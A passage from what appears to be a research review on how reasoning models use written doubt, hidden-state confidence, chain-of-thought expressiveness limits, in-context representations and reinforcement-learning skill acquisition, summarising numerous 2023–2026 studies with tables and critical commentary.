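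d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested a similar cue on right and wrong answers alike. They had a small Qwen model answer each question, then answer again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to go step by step. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. On cryptic crossword clues the two nearly cancelled out, with 5,380 corrected and 5,004 spoiled. Doubt can thus bring a net gain even when nobody knows which answers are wrong, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the task.

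To remove expressions of doubt, Kim and colleagues also blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", and the performance of two distilled models fell by around 10%. The models sometimes used phrases such as "hold on" instead, so the team trained models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when told to proceed without expressing doubt. The table gives the resulting AIME 2024 scores in percent and the number of proactive corrections that GPT-5 had found in each model's earlier solutions.

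| Model | Proactive corrections | Score before | Score after doubt-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 2 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 256 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 209 | 80.0 | 43.3 |

Much of the fall from 80.0% to 43.3%, the most striking result, may come from the sampling settings. For the models before training, Kim and colleagues report the higher of the scores at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 0.7 but only 50.0% at 0. If they tested the doubt-free version at 0, their usual setting for pass@1, the fall at the same temperature is from 50.0% to 43.3%, or two problems out of 30.

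Another difficulty is that the models in the first three rows had hardly any proactive doubt to lose, yet their scores fell too. Some of the drop may be chance, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. Training on 800 short, direct solutions may also do harm in other ways, such as discouraging the model from checking its work or trying alternatives. A comparison with models trained on 800 of their own ordinary solutions would help to separate these effects.

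Training models on solutions that often express doubt had mixed results. The LIMO-v2 dataset contains 800 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models, in which "Wait" appears an average of 77 times per solution. Training on it improved the AIME 2024 scores of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base by a factor of up to 2.6, but made several other models substantially worse. Kim and colleagues noticed that the models that improved had already given words like "Wait" a reasonable probability where the dataset used them, while the models that got worse had given them a far lower one. This fits the idea that expressing doubt is a habit some models pick up more easily than others. But the solutions also contain the stronger models' mathematics, so the improvement may not come from the expressions of doubt.

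In one problem, the task is to find the smallest sphere that can hold any rectangular box with a given surface area and volume. Qwen3-8B-Base tried to find the box with the shortest diagonal and was still repeating the same identity at step 245. After training on LIMO-v2, the model made the same initial mistake, then wrote "Wait, wait a second!" and correctly switched to finding the longest diagonal. Kim and colleagues measured the statistical dependence between the hidden states and the correct answer. It soon collapsed in the first solution but stayed high in the second. It rose where the model evaluated its reasoning, but not at a "Hmm" that expressed no real doubt. This is evidence that some doubts are informative, but the proof requires all of them to be, which two solutions to one problem cannot establish.

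### Whether unspoken uncertainty is inert

Kim and colleagues go further and call unspoken uncertainty "informationally inert" because, they argue, a model chooses each token based on the text so far, not on its earlier internal states.

The text so far determines every hidden state, so a hidden state cannot contain any evidence about the answer that the text lacks. But it can contain the result of a computation on that text, which the model can use at later positions. In each layer, the model turns the vector at every position into a key and a value. At a later position, it compares the vector there with the keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier position, then takes in a weighted mixture of the values. If the model forms an assessment of its solution at layer 20 of one token, it can use that assessment in layers 21 and above at every later token, even if it has written nothing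 about it.

This unspoken route has a limit, because information can only move upwards through the layers. An assessment that forms at layer 20 of a 32-layer model can affect only the remaining 12 layers. Passing it from token to token also uses up layers, until it can influence only the choice of the next word. A written "Wait", like any other token, starts again from the first layer and can set off a new chain of computation. An unwritten assessment can therefore still have an effect, but writing it down lets it influence much more of the computation that follows.

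Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, observed a model using a measure of confidence that it had not put into words. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, then asked how confident it was. A line break separated the answer from the request for a rating. The line break is the same token however confident the model is, so any difference in confidence at that point exists only in the hidden state. When the researchers replaced this state with one from a question on which the model had been less confident, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. A state from a question on which it had been more confident raised the rating.

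They then blocked attention between particular positions. With a short prompt, about 20% of ratings changed when the line break could not attend to the answer, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. About 21% changed when the final position, which produces the rating, could not attend to the line break, mostly at layers 30 to 36. A control block changed about 10%, as did stopping the final position from attending directly to the question and answer. The model had apparently formed its assessment before it was asked for a rating, then retrieved it several layers higher up. The effect is only partial, and with a longer prompt, blocking the final position's attention to the line break changed nothing, probably because the information could travel through other tokens. Several of the tests gave similar results in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

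A model's confidence also affects what it does when it doesn't put that confidence into words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and allowed it to write only a single digit, so it could not express doubt in words. Steering it towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, and steering it towards high confidence on 7.0%. They derived the steering vector by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it did not, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to abstain rather than confidence.

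A model's hidden states also contain more information than the confidence it states. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then judged its own answers, accepting 68% of the wrong ones. To predict which errors it would catch, the team trained a probe on the hidden state just after the answer. They measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen caught error above a randomly chosen missed one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and other outward signs. It also had some success (0.614) at predicting which errors the model could repair, where the outward signs were useless.

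These experiments refute the claim that unspoken signals cannot have any effect. But they used short factual answers, so they don't show how much self-correction in a long mathematical solution depends on such signals. The results are still consistent with a weaker version of Kim and colleagues' claim, that models have more information about their own errors than they act on and that writing it down could help them use it.

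### How "Wait" relates to success

Solutions that contain written doubt are right less often than those that don't, the opposite of what one might expect if written doubt is what makes reasoning work. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro analyzed more than a million solutions from three models at successive stages of training with GRPO. They used GPT-4o to identify places where a model abandoned one strategy for another, which occurred in 6.3% of solutions. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solutions with such a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for solutions without one.

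The gap between those two figures is misleading, because most of the shifts occurred in a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. After adjustment for differences between problems, solutions with a shift were still about 8 percentage points less likely to be right. Shifts did not help later in training either, or when the model's token probabilities indicated the most uncertainty.

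The negative correlation does not show that changing course does harm, because a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is going badly, and comparing attempts at the same problem does not remove that difference. Kim and colleagues found that distilled models wrote doubt words more often on harder tests, and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait" 75% more often than one with 14 billion. The positive effect of deliberately adding "Wait, we need to reconsider" also suggests that the correlation has more to do with when doubt appears than with its effect. Changes of strategy are also much rarer than expressions of doubt. GPT-4o found a change of strategy in at most about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so these results provide little evidence about the many smaller doubts in such text.

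In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that the distilled model R1-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.75% at the start of a new paragraph in wrong solutions and 15.40% in right ones. They also cut solutions off at many points and measured how likely the model was to give the correct answer if it had to answer then. In successful solutions, this probability tended to jump. Some instances of "Wait" came before the jump, often introducing another idea, and others came after it, when the model was checking an answer it had already found.

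The most informative comparison is between R1-32B and s1.1-32B, which were trained from the same Qwen model on about 800,000 and 1,000 examples respectively. s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "Waits" before the jump, but each was only about a quarter as likely to precede a very large rise in the probability of the right answer. Blocking "Wait" and other words typical of wrong solutions lowered R1-32B's average score from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1-32B's rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The blocked words included "But" and "If", so the test does not isolate the effect of writing doubt. The results still suggest that a model can learn to write doubt from very few examples without learning when doubt is useful, and that R1-32B gained more than a habit from its longer training.

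### Confidence in probabilities and in words

Token probabilities also reflect a model's uncertainty, even when the model expresses no doubt in words. Kim and colleagues argue that these probabilities are a poor guide to errors, because in two models the entropy of the next token fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions in five small and mid-sized models. A simple classifier used such features to predict whether an answer to a school word problem was right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. For one model, it nearly reached that score using only the first 300 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, though, it did little better than chance for two of the five models. Token probabilities thus contain more information about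 errors than Kim and colleagues suggest, at least for an outside observer.

Writing a chain of thought can move information about a model's uncertainty from the answer into the chain. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B whether certain objects appeared in photographs. In the version that answers directly, the entropy of the answer separated false "yes" answers from true ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.899. In the version that thinks first, the AUROC was 0.492, no better than guessing. The chain of thought has usually determined the answer before this version gives it, so the answer is almost certain whether it is right or wrong. The average entropy within the chain still partly separated false answers from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.647.

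The loss seems to depend on how developers train the model, since in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking the entropy of the answer kept an AUROC of 0.716 and that of the chain reached 0.759. There were few false "yes" answers (51 for the direct Qwen model, 34 for the thinking one and 35 for GLM), and Singal always had the models choose their most likely token. The result supports the idea that a chain of thought carries a model's uncertainty, but the signal lies in the probabilities of all the chain's tokens, not specifically in words of doubt.

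Reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models when users ask for it directly. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, even on trivia, where they were often about as accurate as the ordinary models. Their stated confidence also became more accurate as the chain of thought went on, which did not happen in the ordinary models.

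To find out which parts of the chain were responsible, Yoon and colleagues removed them one at a time from solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked the model to finish again. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC here measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the TriviaQA questions they found:

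| Chain of thought | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without explicit reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident but better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Removing the alternatives it had considered did more harm, worsening both its calibration and its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Considering other answers therefore seems to matter more for stated confidence than expressing doubt does. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three shortened versions, so the test does not show what doubt contributes to solving hard problems. Yoon and colleagues also added "Wait" to the end of finished chains to make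 the models think longer, but this did not reliably improve their calibration.

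## The view that writing builds a better internal picture of the problem

Most chains of thought contain only a little expressed doubt and consist mainly of calculations, restatements of the problem and attempts at a plan. On the third account, all of this text matters because it changes how the model represents the problem internally. Besides helping the model search through possible answers, writing would let it reach hidden states that it could not have reached just by reading the problem, however well its developers had trained it.

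### How much a transformer can do in one pass

Within each layer, a transformer processes all positions at the same time. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each using the result of the one before, the model can take before choosing the next token. A longer problem adds positions but no layers.

Computer scientists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits may use MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Li,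 Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a stricter limit for models that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. These models can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

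Following a long list of rearrangements is one task that seems to need more than TC0. For example, the list might rearrange a row of five cups numbered 1 to 5. Each instruction is five numbers, which give the old position of the cup that moves into each new position.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| 5 2 3 4 1 | 1 3 4 5 2 |

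A model that writes down the row after each instruction needs only the latest row and the next instruction at each step, while a model that answers immediately has to work out the final row from the whole list of instructions at once. It can't count how often each instruction occurs, as it could when adding numbers, because the order matters.

The model could take a shortcut by merging neighboring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until one instruction is left. Ten rounds would reduce 1,000 instructions to one. But each doubling of the list adds a round, while the number of layers stays the same. NC1 is the class of problems that small circuits can solve when their depth may grow in this way, with the logarithm of the input length. As Li and colleagues recount, David Barrington proved in 1986 that the cup problem is among the hardest in NC1. If a fixed number of layers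 were enough for it, the same would be true of every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

The claim that a single pass is not enough for the cups therefore rests on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. Most complexity theorists believe this, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved or refuted it. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described the lack of strong lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem. AI systems then settled many old questions in the field. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply. Neither result decides whether TC0 equals NC1, nor does anything under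 theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Li and colleagues don't need the assumption for models with a fixed number of bits per number, because mathematicians have already proved that AC0 circuits cannot solve the cup problem.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that what a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it writes for an input of length n:

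| Written steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | At most those that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | All those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, and some others |
| Any power of n | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Tracking the cups takes about n steps, because five cups have only 120 possible orders and a machine can use one state for each. In the proof, the model writes the new state at every step. Attention retrieves the next instruction, and the feed-forward component combines it with the state the model has just written.

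Li and colleagues prove that a model with T written tokens can imitate any circuit of T gates. Each token is the output of one gate. To compute it, the model uses attention to look up the gate's two inputs, which may be tokens it wrote earlier. The circuit can be far deeper than the model because every written token goes back in at the first layer. On this explanation, the tokens have to carry intermediate results, so meaningless filler should work less well.

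Li and colleagues also prove that, for an input of n tokens, writing about log n steps adds almost nothing. Suppose each written token is either 0 or 1. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten, and there are only 1,024 possible chains of that length. A circuit of fixed depth can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written, so parallel search can replace a chain this short. A chain of 1,000 such tokens has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible versions, and as far as anyone knows, parallel search cannot replace a chain that long.

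The proofs concern a model's answers, but they also limit what its hidden states can contain. Suppose that, after the model had read a very long list of instructions, a simple probe could read the final order of the cups from the hidden state at the last token. Attaching the probe to the model as a new output layer would then let it solve the problem in one pass, which the theorem rules out. For long enough lists, the initial representation therefore cannot contain the answer in such a readable form. The architecture imposes this limit regardless of training, so it applies equally to a base model and to a reasoning model trained from it. If the reasoning model solves such a problem and the base model does not, the difference must come from what the reasoning model writes.

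To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained transformers with few layers from scratch on the cup problem. They trained some to give only the answer, others to write the intermediate rows, and a third group to predict the same rows without being able to read its own earlier predictions. The third group tested whether the rows helped only by making the training more informative. Only the models that wrote the rows and read them back did well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Repeated sampling would hide this failure, because ten random guesses include the right number 89% of the time.

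These results are of little help in predicting when a real model needs to write. In principle, a model with 32 layers that completed one round of merging per layer could handle about four billion instructions in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that their proofs cover what a transformer can express, not what it can learn. In their experiment, Li and colleagues gave the models the steps instead of having them discover the steps themselves.

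### Learning to ignore misleading names

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, examined how writing affects the hidden states of a full-sized reasoning model, QwQ-32B. They used Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model rearranges blocks by picking them up, putting them down, stacking them and unstacking them. Each puzzle had four blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces the names with unrelated words. In its original set of names, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". The model may attack a block only if the block is "province" (nothing is on top of it) and "planet" (it is on the table), and there is "harmony" (the hand is empty). The prompt gives all these rules, so the model has the information it needs, but it has to disregard what the words usually mean.

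The new names made the task much harder for every model, but QwQ-32B kept more of its accuracy than most. These are the results on 300 puzzles:

| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Average tokens written, mystery names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 0% | 1,390 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% | 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

Kharlapenko and colleagues made 14 more sets of names, bringing the total to 15. They left one set, made of random letters, out of the analysis because QwQ-32B recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and solved it quickly. On the others, the model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 48%. It did worst with names that suggested a different, coherent activity, such as "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that related words make it harder for the model to disregard their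 usual meanings. But in another test, the model scored 27% with cooking terms and 29% with invented words such as "flixate", so this cannot be the whole explanation.

To follow what the model made of each action, they computed vectors from its hidden states:

1. Every 200 tokens, they found the mentions of an action's name in the preceding 100 tokens and averaged the hidden states there, over many puzzles.
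2. They subtracted the average vector for all four actions, which left what distinguished one action from the others.
3. They averaged the results for the same action over the different sets of names.

In symbols, if r(a, N) is the average from the first step for action a under the set of names N, the vector after the second step is

r̃(a, N) = r(a, N) − (mean of r over all four actions under N)

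and the cross-naming vector is the mean of r̃(a, N) over all N. Whatever is peculiar to "attack" or "illuminate" should mostly cancel out in this mean, leaving what the two words have in common as names for picking up a block. Kharlapenko and colleagues did the same for the words that describe the state of the blocks.

As the model wrote, its vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. The similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model typically stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. The vectors for the ordinary names at first had almost nothing in common with the cross-naming vectors, but they also came to resemble them as the model reasoned, even though a name like "pick up" already described its action.

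Vectors for different actions also became less alike. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was actively telling the actions apart, but it follows largely from the subtraction in the second step of their method. The subtraction makes the four vectors add up to zero, so if a vector grows more similar to the average for its own action, its similarity to the other three has to fall. If the four averages are equally long and a vector's similarity to its own is 0.6, its similarities to the others must average −0.2.

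Convergence was not enough for success either. The distilled DeepSeek model's vectors converged in much the same way, yet the model solved only 8% of the puzzles with the original mystery names.

### Changing the vectors to see what they do

To find out whether the refined vectors help the model, Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted them early. They took the beginnings of QwQ-32B's solutions to 100 other puzzles per set of names. Wherever an action or state word appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they mixed the hidden state h at one layer with the vector v that the model would normally reach only at 7,000 tokens:

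h′ = ⅔ h + ⅓ v

They rescaled the result to the original length of h and let the model continue. The table gives the average change in accuracy over 14 sets of names, in percentage points, with standard errors.

| Layer | Vectors from the same names | Cross-naming vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 ± 0.8 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| 30 | +0.6 ± 1.3 | +1.4 ± 1.2 |
| 40 | +0.6 ± 0.9 | +1.4 ± 0.6 |
| 50 | +0.4 ± 1.0 | +0.9 ± 0.6 |

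Random vectors at layer 20 changed accuracy by −0.4 ± 1.1 points. Three of the eight gains in the table are significant at the 5% level, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests.

Accuracy rose much more with some sets of names. It rose by up to 11 points from 33% with the original mystery names, and by up to 9 points from 5% with the gardening names. These figures use the best of the four layers for each set, which exaggerates the effect. Even if steering did nothing, the best of four independent results would average about one standard deviation above zero.

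In the first ten layers, random vectors also improved accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that any disturbance there weakens the misleading meanings of the words. This is plausible, but it means that gains in early layers are not evidence of a better picture of the puzzle. In a smaller test, the team gave actions each other's vectors, for example using the vector for stacking in place of the one for picking up. Accuracy fell in the middle layers but rose from about layer 30 onwards, by about as much as with the right vectors from the same names. The gains at layer 20 are therefore easier to attribute to the content of the vectors than those at layer 40.

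In another experiment, called symbolic patching, they completely replaced the hidden states of the action and state words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with vectors built from the cross-naming averages. The model did consistently better with the right vectors than with shuffled ones. But it still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles when they used a single vector for all the actions. It could presumably recover what it needed from the surrounding words and the rules in the prompt, so the vectors for the action and state words are only part of its picture of the puzzle.

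The best evidence that the model uses the refined vectors is that subtracting them lowered accuracy more than subtracting shuffled ones did. The difference was 2.9 ± 1.06 points when the vectors were subtracted between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 from layer 10 to layer 30, and 2.3 ± 0.99 points when the subtraction stopped at layer 20. These effects are small, but the subtraction covered only 2,000 tokens of solutions that often ran to more than 15,000, so the model had plenty of time to rebuild the vectors. The results also come from one model and one kind of puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues expect similar results for other planning tasks with a fixed set of actions, but have not tested this.

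### The base model adapts as well

None of this shows that reasoning training improved the model's ability to form representations. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B's solutions to its base model to read and computed the same vectors. The base model's vectors converged across names in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. Seed-OSS-36B, a model from another developer, also showed convergence in both its base and finished versions.

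The vectors developed almost alike when models with different weights read the same text, but changed a great deal between the early and late parts of the text when the weights stayed the same. So most of the improvement in these vectors must come from the text, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that probes become more accurate mainly while a model writes. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba trained further to make QwQ-32B, could already turn such a text into a better representation, but it doesn't write one itself. It stopped after an average of 1,390 tokens on the mystery puzzles, long before the vectors level off.

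The comparison does not show whether the base model could use its improved representation to solve the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to steer the base model, but it broke down on texts this long. Training may have taught QwQ-32B to use the representation as well as to write the text that produces it. Having the base model continue QwQ-32B's solutions from 7,000 tokens, and counting how many it could finish, would test this directly.

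### Structures that a model encodes but cannot use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that a model can form a good representation and still be unable to do much with it. They arranged unrelated words on a 4 by 4 or 5 by 5 grid that the models never saw, then gave the models a long random walk over it, a sequence in which each word was a neighbor of the one before. In other tests, they arranged the words in a line and listed pairs of neighbors. The hidden states of three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B gradually came to reflect these arrangements, so that words close together on the grid had similar vectors.

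The models could usually continue the walk with a valid next word when it was part of their own reply, but they often failed when the same walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the reply. Their representations of the grid were just as good when the walk was in the user's message, and if anything slightly better.

The models did worse still when they had to apply a rule. After the walk, Lepori and colleagues gave them examples in which each word was followed by the word two places below it on the grid, then asked what should follow a new word. On the smaller grid, accuracy reached only about 40%, and even this may overstate how well the models used the grid. The rule allows only eight pairs there, which together contain all 16 words. Six examples and the question use 13 of them, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining three would be right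 a third of the time.

Some models scored above 75% when Lepori and colleagues stated the coordinates of every word in the prompt, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. They call a representation inert if researchers can read it from the hidden states but it plays no part in the model's response. By this standard, similarity between vectors, as in the Blocksworld study, is not enough to show that a model understands anything better. The steering and subtraction experiments address this objection, but their effects were small.

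Reasoning models could in principle get around the problem by working out the grid in words. Lepori and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on walks of 1,500 steps. Some did much better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on the grids. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at naming a valid next word, even on grids, but a model can do this without any map by finding an earlier mention of the current word and copying the word that followed it.

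Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates. They could also usually identify the grid and its size from the walk, although the lenient grading did not check where they placed the words. Their main difficulty was therefore turning the walk into a usable map. Specifying the grid's size and the kind of rule helped but did not fully solve the problem.

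Lepori and colleagues suggest that models might use such structures better if the information were available to earlier layers. Writing coordinates down makes them available to those layers. A chain of thought may therefore help mainly by putting an existing representation into a form the model can use, rather than by creating a new one. But the model has to write the right things. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when Lepori and colleagues cut its reasoning to 128 tokens, whereas Flash often did much better with no written reasoning. They suggest this may be because Flash, without a faulty chain of thought to follow, had to rely on the representation it had formed while reading.

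## The view that training teaches new skills

Writing can only help a model represent a problem better if what it writes is useful. On the fourth account, reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures it could not carry out before, as well as making it use familiar ones more often. This is hard to prove for ordinary models, because nobody knows everything in their pretraining data and because a model that fails a problem a hundred times may solve it on the next attempt. The best evidence comes from problems that a base model fails in very many attempts and from artificial tasks that it cannot have seen before.

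### Longer training on unfamiliar tasks

In the 2025 ProRL study, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether earlier training runs had been too short to add new skills. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, compared with 450 in the run by Yue and colleagues. The training data contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model had failed in every sample. One of these, a planning task called Boxnet, was not in the training data.

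*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes similar training from the same base model. One of its techniques is to update the reference copy that the model must stay close to, so that the model can keep moving away from its starting point. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The largest gain came on the kind of task that pretraining data probably covers least, but sharpening could also produce these gains in accuracy.

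*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same contrast using pass@k. On Zebra puzzles, which involve deducing from clues who has which attributes, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters both solved more problems than their base models could. On AIME, the smaller model's base caught up with it as k increased, while the larger model stayed ahead of its base throughout.

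In Wu and colleagues' more severe test, ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model never did, although it failed a larger number that the base model solved. The base model cannot solve those 48 questions often, but a model with a success rate of one in 50,000 would still have about an 85% chance of failing on all 8,192 samples. A model may also fail an unfamiliar puzzle every time because it gives its answer in the wrong format, a problem that Oh and colleagues reduced with their lenient parser.

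### Putting known functions together

Artificial tasks give researchers more control over what a model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change strings of characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles its first letter, then func_16(func_15(cat)) is "ttac", which nobody could guess from the names.

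Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned all 25 functions one at a time. It solved problems with the definitions in view, and the team then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did. Next, they divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. They trained one version to imitate its own correct solutions and the others with reinforcement learning.

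| Second stage of training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that used only pairs of nested functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's single steps, but had practised combining steps only on strings, reached 35% on three-step Countdown problems. After reinforcement learning on nested functions, the model rarely ignored or misread the nesting, and most of its remaining errors (55%) were mistakes in applying a single function.

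Sharpening could also explain these accuracies. Before it practised combinations, the model already solved about 5% of the three-function problems. If it had a 5% chance on each of them, 60 attempts per problem would solve about 95%. But Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. On the hardest combinations, pass@k was near zero for the starting model and much higher after training. On problems the starting model could already solve, training only made correct answers more frequent. They argue that an average over easy and hard problems can therefore hide a skill that training added.

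Other experiments also suggest that practice on combinations matters. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model started with 4.8% accuracy on unfamiliar chains of four functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and the same amount of training on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that first learned single skills and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning scored 36.9% on a test of generalization, compared with 10.5% for one that had imitated complete solutions.

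In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. Their model learned to solve problems whose tree shapes were absent from its training. It learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and had lasting trouble with trees whose deep branches were on the right. A general tendency to write longer solutions would not explain why shape matters among trees of the same depth.

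*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by chaining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. After training on such pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on separate problems. These figures are averages over eight attempts per problem, so they don't show whether the model could already solve the same chains with more attempts.

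### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

Llama's training data presumably already included a lot of code, which is full of nested functions, before Yuan and colleagues trained it further. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened a general tendency to work through nested functions from the inside out. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They avoid the problem by training a small transformer from scratch, so they know exactly what its training data contains.

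Their task uses an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three different strings, and no string belongs to two letters, so each string also contracts back to exactly one letter. In their example, "nd" contracts to q, "iq" to s, and "qs" to a. The word "ndiq" therefore contracts to a single letter in three steps:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

In pretraining, the model saw random chains of such single expansions and contractions. It was then trained with GRPO to contract a whole word to a given letter, with a reward for reaching that letter in the correct format. Within a limit of 256 tokens, the model could solve the easiest of five levels one contraction at a time. The ordinary solution was one step longer at each higher level, so the model had to find shortcuts to stay within the limit. It could merge successive steps, as in going from "qiq" straight to "a", or carry out independent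 steps together, as in going from "ndiq" straight to "qs". Pretraining contained neither kind of shortcut.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single contractions. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most merged steps had already appeared at an earlier checkpoint, so the model was reusing them rather than finding new shortcuts by chance each time.

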